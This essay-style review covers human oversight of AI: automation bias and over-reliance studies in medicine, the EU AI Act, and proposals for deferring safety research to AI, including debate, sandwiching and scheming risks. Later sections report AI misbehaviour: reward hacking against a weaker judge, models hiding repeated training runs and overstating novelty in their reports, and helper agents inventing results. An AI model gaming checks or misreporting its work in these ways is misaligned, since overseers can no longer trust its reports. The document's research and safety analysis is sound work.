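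The definition also counts errors as over-reliance when people could not have avoided them. In the earlier example with 100 patients, the AI was right in about 36 of its 42 disagreements with the doctor. If the doctor always follows the AI, the other six count as over-reliance, even if nothing about those six patients could have shown her that the AI was wrong.

Researchers label the same behaviour differently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of reliance measures, compares three labelling schemes. Switching from a wrong answer to the AI's right one is "correct AI reliance" in one scheme and "beneficial over-reliance" in another.

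### Judging the policy instead of the case

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) judge people by the results they could expect from how they use the advice. Suppose eight of the doctor's 42 disagreements with the AI involve blurred scans, and she is right in five of those eight but in only one of the other 34. Her best policy is to trust herself on blurred scans and the AI on the rest. She then gets 92 patients right, two more than if she always followed the AI.

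Under that policy she follows the AI in 34 of the 42 disagreements, or 81 percent. But if she followed it in 34 disagreements chosen at random, she would get only about 84 patients right. Guo and colleagues call this *discrimination loss*, because she follows the AI as often as she should but in the wrong cases. If she always follows it, she gets two fewer patients right because of *reliance loss*, which comes from following it too much or too little. Telling the doctor how accurate the AI is might correct how often she follows it, but only a sign such as the blur can help her choose the right cases.

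The official can meet this standard without knowing the answer, because a policy can be sensible even if this report turns out to be wrong. But someone must still estimate how accurate the system and the official are in different situations.

### Judges who know that the AI is usually right

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, put people in nearly the same position as the official. They told participants that an AI model was right most of the time but not always, then asked them two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine, and Lojban, an invented language. The model alone answered 75 percent of the questions correctly.

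In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, discussed them with the model, and then gave final answers. Their accuracy rose from 55 to 71 percent, but they would have scored 75 percent by copying the answers the model gave when asked directly. The model's answer was wrong on one of each person's four questions. People got 72 of these 192 questions right but about 100 of the other 576 wrong, so they lost more correct answers than they gained by departing from the model.

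In 20 of the 72 successes, the judges contributed little because the model supported the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, the judges caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from its replies, or did both. Recchia and colleagues warn that a model with consistent but false beliefs would contradict itself less often.

In the second experiment, which gave participants much more time, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read a long answer from the model and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. They were right 74 percent of the time, or 73 percent when they also had the model's suggestions on what to look up. Research made them more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones, despite a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

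Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became surer of an answer whenever they confirmed a claim in it. An argument for the wrong verdict in a legal case may describe nine rules correctly and misapply the tenth. Someone who looks up the nine will feel that they have checked the answer. The official could likewise become too sure of the treaty report after confirming that every speech it quotes took place.

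Another ten people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73 percent, and two beat all 106 other participants. Ten people are too few to settle anything, but the result suggests that reading the model's answer first may have replaced research that people could have done well themselves. The models in both experiments are now old. A newer one would make fewer errors, but the remaining errors would probably be harder to spot.

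### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Doctors trained to evaluate AI output critically can still be misled by it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included this skill. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's suggestions, which about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the cases.

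The doctors whose AI advice had been altered to be wrong in three of the six cases scored 73.3 percent for their diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 percent for the others. The adjusted difference was 14 points across all six cases, or an average of 28 points in each altered case if all the harm came from those three. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether doctors would do better alone than with an adviser that is wrong half the time.

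Real systems are usually wrong much less often. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists made diagnoses with and without an AI system. The system was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. With its help, pathologists corrected 477 diagnoses they had got wrong alone and made 32 new errors.

The AI rarely misled the pathologists, mainly because it was rarely wrong. Their final diagnosis matched the AI's error in 93 of the 120 cases where it was wrong, but in 81 of those they had already been wrong without it. That leaves at most 39 cases in which the pathologist had been right alone and the AI was wrong. In 12 of these, or at least 31 percent, the pathologist switched to the AI's error.

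Experience gives some protection against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions had all been right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the rest.

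People may defer to human advice as readily as to AI advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment in which humans wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy whichever label it had.

Doctors may also be less suggestible in ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients. A statistical classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not, so the doctors evidently did not copy its assessments wholesale. But the comparison doesn't show what they did when the chatbot was wrong.

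### Are people and AI better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

When people were better than the AI at the task, people and the AI together beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, they fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. The table gives accuracy in two experiments they cite and in the two by Recchia and colleagues.

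| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Law, medicine and Lojban, after a conversation | 55% | 75% | 71% |
| Law, medicine and Lojban, after online research | 73% | 75% | 74% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a subject well can also tell when to trust themselves. If they are right, human review is less likely to correct a system more expert than its reviewers, because such reviewers are the least able to find its mistakes.

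Better AI has not yet changed the pattern. In October 2026 the same team published *AutoAnalysis*, a continually updated review in which AI agents find the studies and extract the results. It covers 420 papers on generative AI (AI that produces text or images), few of which were in the earlier review. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse by 0.35 than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, since few experiments tested the AI alone. The agents may also have misread some papers, and the team checked only small samples by hand.

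### Why wrong advice is hard to resist

*Anchoring* is people's tendency to stay too close to the first figure they see. Researchers measure the influence of advice on a numerical estimate with the formula

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an official estimates a probability of 40 percent, sees the system's estimate of 90 percent, and moves to 70. The official has given the advice a weight of 30/50, or 0.6, which may be justified. If the official and the system are equally accurate and make unrelated errors, the best weight is 0.5, and a more accurate system should get more weight. Anchoring is a mistake when people give advice more weight than its accuracy justifies.

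Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, studied anchoring and time pressure together. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the same side of 25 percent as the true value, since a common genetic test needs at least that share. The AI improved overall performance, but in about 7 percent of the assisted estimates, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong estimate after seeing a wrong one from the AI.

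Half of the images had a time limit. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate, and the experts relied more on the AI when time was limited. Some reversals probably had nothing to do with the AI, because people who estimate the same image twice will sometimes cross the 25 percent line anyway. Rosbach and colleagues cite mixed results from other fields, including a study in which people relied on automation less when time was short.

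Checking also takes effort and seldom finds an error. If a full check in the lung trial had taken five minutes, a pathologist would have spent nearly four hours on checks per AI error. Skipping the check looks sensible almost every time. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, notes that people defer more as an answer becomes harder to verify. People would then defer most where a mistake is most likely to go unnoticed.

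Finally, people cannot learn from errors that never come to light. Suppose the ministry acts on 50 of the system's reports, ten of which are wrong, but only one of the ten causes visible trouble. Staff will remember the system as having been wrong once in 50 reports, when it was wrong once in five. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "calibration debt" for the growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they should.

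### Losing the skill to take over

Relying on AI can also weaken the skills of the person who is supposed to step in when it fails. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. Before the introduction, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of examinations. Afterwards, the rate was 22.4 percent in examinations they performed without the AI.

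The doctors may have searched less carefully once they got used to the AI's prompts. But the study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. It also doesn't show how long the effect lasts or whether practice would reverse it.

If the effect is real, lack of practice, like fatigue, can make a doctor worse than the AI at the difficult cases it passes to her. The hospital will not notice unless it keeps testing her without the AI.

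Doctors could work without AI on a random share of cases, which would preserve their skill and measure it, but those patients would get worse care if the AI helps. Using old cases with known outcomes avoids this harm, though doctors may concentrate harder in a test than in routine work.

### Do the remedies work?

A person who answers before seeing the AI's answer cannot anchor on it. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), with 70 American doctors and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its diagnosis with the doctor's and comment on both. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 percent. Those who answered first scored 75 percent before seeing it and 82 percent afterwards. The AI alone scored 87 percent.

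The difference between 85 and 82 was not statistically significant, and the trial was too small to detect a gap of that size reliably. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's answer first did significantly better, by 8.9 points. Anchoring could explain this if the AI is better than the doctor, because anchoring on a good answer improves the result. Judging before seeing the AI's answer is more valuable when the AI's accuracy is unknown, because it leaves a record of the person's independent judgment.

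The AI anchored on the doctor's view too. When it received that view along with the case, its own list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent when it went first. Its apparent second opinion partly repeated the doctor's, so the ministry should get the treaty system's estimate before telling it what the specialist thinks.

In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that made people wait for an AI's suggestion, ask for it, or answer before seeing it. In an experiment with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than when they were immediately shown the suggestion and an explanation. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, so a company that chooses its interface by user satisfaction would probably drop those designs.

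A second reviewer helps only if the two reviewers make different mistakes. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists misread 54.5 percent of the mammograms. If two such readers made unrelated errors, both would be wrong on about 30 percent of these mammograms. If both followed the same wrong suggestions, the figure would still be 54.5 percent. At least one of the two should therefore read the mammogram without seeing the AI's answer.

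**Explanations.** *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only if it lets the reader check the answer. Suppose an AI says that a maze has a way out. A list of the features that influenced the AI doesn't help the reader check this, but a line drawn through the maze lets anyone confirm it in seconds. The paper reviews 29 experimental results. In all five where the explanation allowed such a check, people with AI did better than either people or AI alone. They did so in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people may have done as well with just the AI's answer and its confidence.

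The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking after the results were known. One of the five successes is also doubtful. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data from that study and found that, on factual questions, people did worse if they questioned the model for more than one turn. The participants may have succeeded by answering what they knew and deferring on the rest, without checking anything.

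Other explanations can still raise scores by making people follow the AI more often. That would fit the 2026 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Following the AI more often helps when the AI is right, but *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the harm.

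Dividing the work may help more than any of these. In the same review, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, although the division may not have caused the gain. For instance, the treaty system could search 10,000 pages for relevant passages, and the specialist could judge what they imply.

### Is a human reviewer better than none?

Kasneci and Kasneci call much human review "fictional human oversight". A reviewer who lacks time, evidence, expertise or authority may approve everything, while the organisation records that a person checked it. A high approval rate could mean either that the AI is very good or that reviewers are not really checking its work.

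Defenders of human review can reply that it does not have to make the reviewer and the AI together better than the AI alone. Gaube and colleagues note that oversight can also reduce harm in less demanding ways, when people take over from a failing system or catch clearly inadequate outputs. A tired nurse with only a minute to check may still notice a dose a hundred times too high. Review also makes someone answerable to patients and courts for the decision. But this accountability is worth little if the reviewer could not have prevented the error, and it may even protect the managers who set the impossible workload.

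Both sides can be right, as in this invented example. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors in 10,000 decisions, 20 of them gross and 80 subtle. A hurried reviewer catches 18 of the gross errors and 4 of the subtle ones. If she also overturns 50 of the 9,900 correct decisions, total errors rise from 100 to 128. Her review is still worthwhile if gross errors do much more harm than the rest. But it is not a good reason to give the AI more serious cases, because she misses 76 of the 80 subtle errors.

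Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a system's output), override the output and stop the system. For some systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces, at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

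These rules cover the reviewer's authority but not how a reviewer can recognise a wrong output when nobody knows the right one. They also exempt systems used only for national security, which may include the treaty system.

Under the Act's original timetable, Article 14 would apply to most high-risk uses, such as hiring, from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Organisations should check which dates are in force.

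An organisation can test whether its review works. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend measuring how long reviewers spend on each case, how often they override the AI, and how many deliberately planted errors they catch. The ministry could plant a mistranslated cable or a speech with the wrong date in a draft report and see whether the specialist notices. Catching every planted error of this kind would show that she reads carefully, but she might still miss a mistaken conclusion drawn from accurate documents.

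## Research and strategy work that no human can check

To decide whether a newly trained model is safe to use, an AI company must choose which dangers to look for, design experiments, and judge what the results imply about situations too dangerous to try. AI systems are taking over more of this kind of work. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development in August 2026. When Claude leads a task, it completes most of it from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves the result.

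A person approving a translation can compare it with the original, but a person approving a system's conclusion that a new model will never turn against its users has nothing similar to compare it with. That person may also know less about the subject than the system does. Similarly, if the ministry asked the treaty system to plan ten years of relations with the foreign government, officials would see the results of the plan they followed but never those of the plans they rejected.

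### The case for preparing to defer

Greenblatt and Stastny think people may eventually have to hand such work over to AI systems, and they discuss how to do it less dangerously in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026). By "deferring" they mean letting AI systems do virtually all the work of building their successors, dealing with outside threats and choosing a strategy, which is much more than adopting one assessment. People would keep the power to change the systems or shut them down, and would still decide long-term questions such as how to govern the world.

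The pressure to defer to AI systems comes from speed and competition. If 10,000 copies of a system each work 50 times as fast as a person, together they do about 250 years of one person's work every hour. A company that waited for people to check it all would fall behind less careful rivals. Greenblatt and Stastny say that deferring in a rush poses huge risks, and they would much prefer more time, but they think deferring is probably the best option left for a developer that cannot get more time.

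The systems would need to do good conceptual research, foresee safety problems, and make strategic decisions with little feedback. They would also need to be *aligned*, meaning here that they really try to do what people want, even on work that nobody can check, and keep trying over the equivalent of decades of work. The target is roughly to match a group of conscientious human safety researchers. This may seem a poor guarantee because such researchers disagree sharply with one another, but Greenblatt and Stastny reply that any plan relying on human researchers has the same weakness.

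They recommend deferring to systems only slightly more capable than the work requires, and probably no more capable than top human experts, though much faster. More capable systems would be harder to oversee, more likely to deceive people deliberately, and better able to do harm. They would also work faster, but that matters little if people are the bottleneck. Suppose people need three months to prepare the handover, and the work itself would take them 20 months. A system that works 20 times as fast as people would finish four months from now, and one that works 500 times as fast would finish in just over three.

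However, the minimum may already be very high. If the work requires a system that learns from scarce evidence as efficiently as the best human experts, that system could train on far more experience than any person gets and might soon surpass everyone. Greenblatt and Stastny guess that the work does not require such efficient learning, but they are not confident.

The systems need not be perfect at the start. The hope is that they will be in a "Basin of Good Deference", meaning they are good enough to make their successors wiser and better aligned, and that those successors will do the same in turn. If each generation has a 5 percent chance of making a disastrous mistake about the next, the chance of at least one disaster over ten generations is about 40 percent. If the risk starts at 5 percent but halves with each generation, the total stays below 10 percent however many generations there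 are.

So the plan depends on the risk shrinking. Greenblatt and Stastny are fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but they don't know how hard it is to reach. They guess that systems with a good start would have a better than 90 percent chance of managing the risks, with perhaps a month's lead over rivals.

### Testing behaviour on uncheckable work

A good start requires that the system is not deliberately deceptive. Greenblatt and Stastny mostly assume that someone has separately ruled out *scheming*, which means pretending to be aligned while pursuing a different goal. They also assume that nobody has tampered with the training data or hijacked the system, and that it does not behave differently when it recognises a test. These are large assumptions. They think scheming probably makes up most of the risk that would remain for a careful developer with months to spare.

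With those problems set aside, a developer could learn something from how a system behaves. The developer could give the system problems from a field that people understand better, such as string theory, after removing the known results from its training data. It could also ask for forecasts from a system with no training in forecasting, and see whether it organises the work sensibly. Trials could be long, since each copy running at 50 times human speed would do nearly five years of work in five weeks.

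But people might then need years to judge the result, because checking a messy conceptual argument is often not much quicker than producing one. Greenblatt and Stastny regard this as the main difficulty. Their partial answer is to vary the quality of human supervision during training, on tasks that people can check, and measure how much the system's behaviour suffers. If a system trained by hurried reviewers behaves almost as well as one trained by careful reviewers, the limits of human review may matter less on harder tasks too, though this is an extrapolation. Greenblatt and Stastny expect such tests to help developers improve their systems but not to give high assurance, and predict "a huge mess" if a company has only a few months.

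### How sound studies can support a wrong conclusion

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute think the plan could fail even if no system is scheming. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a programme in which AI agents and people research the next system and estimate the probability that it is not scheming. This estimate, the overall safety assessment, could convincingly show a low risk and still be badly wrong.

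They trace the danger to tasks that lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding what a test implies. A developer cannot give a powerful system the chance to do real damage to see what it does, so researchers rely on indirect measures such as honesty tests. Someone then has to judge how much these measures reveal.

Another is combining pieces of evidence that may be wrong for the same reason. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the new system is safe but share an assumption. Suppose the system is initially as likely to be scheming as safe, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the system is safe as if it is scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1 percent. Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case a scheming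 system would produce the same reassuring results as a safe one. The chance of scheming is then about 9 percent and, as with Curveball's reports, more papers that share the assumption would hardly lower it.

Human research has these problems too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect them to be worse in AI research. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI systems also make strange mistakes. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model under test. Copies of one model have the same blind spots, and even models from different companies often make the same errors. Agents may also produce more research than anyone can read, or use arguments that no human can follow.

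In most sciences, later work exposes such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, and physicists abandoned the idea after new experiments and Einstein's special relativity. But a mistaken safety assessment may lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

If Bowkis and colleagues are right, the basin may not exist where people most need it. If a system misjudges its successor, a more capable and possibly misaligned system will make the next assessment. Their argument shows how this could happen but not how likely it is.

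However, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) observed one of these effects in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model on maths problems and rewarded it when a weaker AI judge accepted its solutions. The rewards kept rising while the model's accuracy fell, because it was learning to produce wrong solutions that the judge would accept. The researchers could see this because they had the correct answers.

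### Finished research that the models have not seen

One substitute for checking is to test the system on a question whose answer is known but withheld from it. The ministry could do this with a past treaty crisis. Two teams tried it with finished research in 2026.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a new way of training AI models. Epoch compared their methods with one that human researchers had recently published. At similar training times, Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's brought no improvement.

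The models' reports made their work look better than it was. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a good score more likely by chance. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, even if the method does nothing. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" while it worked, but its report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's report left them out. Both models also overstated how novel their methods were. Owen and Bye could not tell how much of this was intentional, but they concluded that a person would have to check all of the models' research. They could check this work by examining the runs and comparing scores, but a conclusion about whether a system is safe is much harder to check.

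*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on research questions with no single score to improve. The questions came from two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when new data differ from the data a model expects. For each question, agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 to spend on the model, plus money for experiments. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

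An ordinary conference would have been a weaker test. When two committees at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, reviewed the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Developers can also keep submitting papers until one is accepted. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) reports four attempts at fully automated papers. Three failed, and one passed human and AI review. Reporting only the successful attempt would have made the method look reliable.

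The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues did all the engineering without help, and their early ideas resembled the original authors' own. But they tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets and soon gave them up. In the project on detecting changed data, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model and, when these failed, concluded that no such signal would work, which one of the original authors called "a huge leap".

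An AI reviewer that the agents consulted never accepted a draft, and it pointed out many of the same faults as the human experts did. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have reached the same verdicts. The rejections therefore don't show that AI systems can already judge research better than they can do it.

Unlike Epoch, Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the final papers hid or misrepresented results. This may be because Epoch's models had a score to beat, while these agents could report a negative finding. The lead agent also had instructions to check its helpers' work, and it caught five cases in which the helpers had invented or misrepresented results.

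Two projects is a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. But when they repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, it failed in much the same way. More recently, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch's standard for its own employees. This evidence may become outdated quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

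These tests also become less useful over time. By the time Epoch published its results, newer models had probably seen the human paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published method without crediting it. A developer can replace the questions with unpublished ones, but only ones that people have already answered.

### Training on easy tasks

Another substitute is easy-to-hard generalisation, in which developers train a system only on tasks that people can check. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of training a system to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will then design good new ones. If the existing tests do not measure honesty, the system may learn to reproduce their faults. Developers also cannot find out whether the skill has carried over unless someone can score the new designs.

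Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, propose a way to test part of this hope. They divide what people want into many separate requirements, each with its own test cases and passing score. For example, a self-driving car must avoid collisions in rare emergencies, even if it imitates ordinary human driving well. The developer trains the system on some requirements and tests it on new ones.

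They measure failure by the square of the amount by which the system misses a passing score, on a scale from 0 to 1. To estimate how much worse the system does on new requirements than on old ones, to within ε and with probability at least 1 − δ, their simplest method needs

N = 8 ln(4/δ) / ε²

new requirements, with 1/ε test cases each. For an error of at most 0.1 with 95 percent confidence, that is about 3,500 new requirements with ten cases each.

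The proof assumes that the new requirements are a random sample of everything people want. If nobody can write a test for good judgment about AI safety, that requirement will never be in the sample, and a system could pass all 3,500 tests without having good judgment. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua accept that choosing requirements that capture people's intentions is an open problem. Their results are mathematical and do not show how well any actual system generalises.

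The experimental evidence is mixed. Easy-to-hard training did well on only some of the tests by Canavan and colleagues. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes experiments on how far misbehaviour trained in one domain spreads to others. It spread less on tasks that the models had learned less well. If good behaviour spreads in the same way, which nobody has shown, it will carry over least to the work that a model finds hardest.

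### Breaking the work into parts

Scalable oversight methods aim to let people supervise AI work they could not evaluate unaided. Several divide a hard question into easier ones. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains one of these, iterated amplification, in which developers combine answers to the easier questions to train a system on the hard one. Another approach rewards each step of a system's reasoning separately. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), the evidence for this approach comes mainly from mathematics and programming, where someone can verify a single step. Open-ended work often has no such steps.

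A reviewer of the rejected paper on detecting changed data could have confirmed that each experiment ran correctly and that the numbers matched the code. But the paper's worst faults were in choosing what to test and in drawing a general conclusion from only a few failures, and a reviewer who saw only the separate experiments could have missed both.

Bowkis and colleagues expect some parts to need difficult judgments too. Dividing the work still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they do not know how often that is true of safety research. Someone must also combine the parts. Existing methods mostly assume this is straightforward, as it is in a deductive argument, but a safety assessment combines many uncertain findings that may share a mistake.

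One proposal is to have an AI system condense a large body of research into a few new studies. A second system would try to predict the conclusions of the original research from those studies alone, and the developer would score the studies by how accurate the predictions were. People could then read a handful of papers carefully instead of skimming thousands. But the score rewards agreement with the original conclusions, so if the whole body of research relies on a false assumption, the condensed version probably will too.

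### Debate

In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge decides between them. A judge who could not have found a mistake alone may still recognise it when the opposing system points it out. Researchers often compare debate with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single system that argues for one answer. The official with the treaty report is in roughly the same position as the judge in consultancy.

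Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, compared debate with a single adviser in experiments with 507 people. The questions concerned little-known scientific and technical developments, and about half the participants started with a false belief about the topic. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in three short turns each. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent with debate but did not improve with a single adviser, going from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

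Debate clearly helped people who had started with false beliefs, but random guessing would have been right half the time. Combining several people's judgments by weighted voting gave the best result, raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

AI judges mostly gained less. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0, a drop that could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also let panels of AI judges discuss their answers. In panels of similar judges, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected itself. In more varied panels, the opposite happened.

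*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. In its experiments, a strong model answered programming and logic problems, a critic assessed each answer, and a weaker model judged it. The critic helped the judge in three of five pairs of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and an overseer would find such a rule hard to apply, because testing whether the critic is better than the judge requires knowing some of the correct answers.

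Debate may be more useful during training. Kenton and colleagues repeated their maths experiment with a critic that earned a reward for convincing the judge that a solution was wrong. The model's best accuracy was 72.6 percent without the critic and 74.7 percent with it. A model rewarded for correct answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed 45 percent of the gap. The judge also stayed accurate for much longer. That may matter more than the two extra points, because a developer without correct answers cannot tell when a model has started getting worse and training should stop.

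The critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, until Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to at most 150 words. However, some real errors take longer than that to explain. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on research without checkable answers. Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight methods in production.

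### Non-experts overseeing, with experts holding the answer

Researchers can imitate the problem of overseeing a superior system by choosing questions that experts can answer and asking non-experts to supervise. They call this *sandwiching*, because the AI system's ability lies between that of the non-experts and that of the experts. A useful measure of a method's success is

share of gap closed = (accuracy with the method − accuracy alone) / (expert accuracy − accuracy alone)

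Carro and colleagues ran roughly this kind of trial in their debate experiment. Assuming experts would have been right 95 percent of the time, debate closed about 30 percent of the gap. Participants in the study by Recchia and colleagues were in a similar position, and their online research made them surer of the AI's wrong answers.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest a harder version, in which one team would have an AI agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team would try to find them with AI help. This would show which kinds of error each review method misses, including errors that look nothing like human errors.

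Such trials are the most direct test of an oversight method, but the experts' answers they use as the reference standard may contain mistakes. It is also uncertain whether a student supervising a system that knows as much as a professor resembles a professor supervising a system that knows more than anyone. Elasky and colleagues cite research in which every method tested succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger. A developer could measure that decline at several gaps in ability between overseer and system and extrapolate from it, but the trend might change once the system passes the best human experts.

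### Buying time to check

A developer could instead wait while people examine the work. Greenblatt and Stastny think testing would be much easier with a few years to do it than with a few months. But less careful rivals may get ahead in the meantime. Suppose using a new system today carries a 10 percent risk of disaster, and six months of checking would reduce the risk to 4 percent. Waiting is then worthwhile if it adds less than six percentage points of risk from other sources. An agreement that makes rivals wait too would reduce that added risk.

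Bodkin and colleagues propose slowing work down only where people have stopped understanding it. In their "comprehension audits", an independent auditor picks an experiment or a change to an AI system and asks the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If they can't, they must stop work on it, and on any release that depends on it, until they can. A team that fails repeatedly loses its permission to release anything. Other proposals would cap the computing power used for research that makes AI more capable, or make companies wait before using a new model for AI research.

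The audits address a problem that already exists. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI work will overwhelm human reviewers long before its difficulty does, and they quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". If they are right, extra time is valuable now, because people could still understand most of the work if they read it.

An audit cannot guarantee that the work is right, since a team can explain an experiment perfectly while making the same mistaken assumption as the auditor. The proposal also does not require staff to explain a model's behavior beyond what the industry already understands. That is reasonable, because nobody could pass otherwise, but a safety assessment may depend on an explanation that goes further.

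The company also has an interest in how it uses the time. Greenblatt and Stastny point out that an honest system with good judgment might say its developer has been reckless and should slow down. The company could ignore the advice, or train the next version not to give it. Outsiders would then hear only that the company's most capable system had raised no objection.
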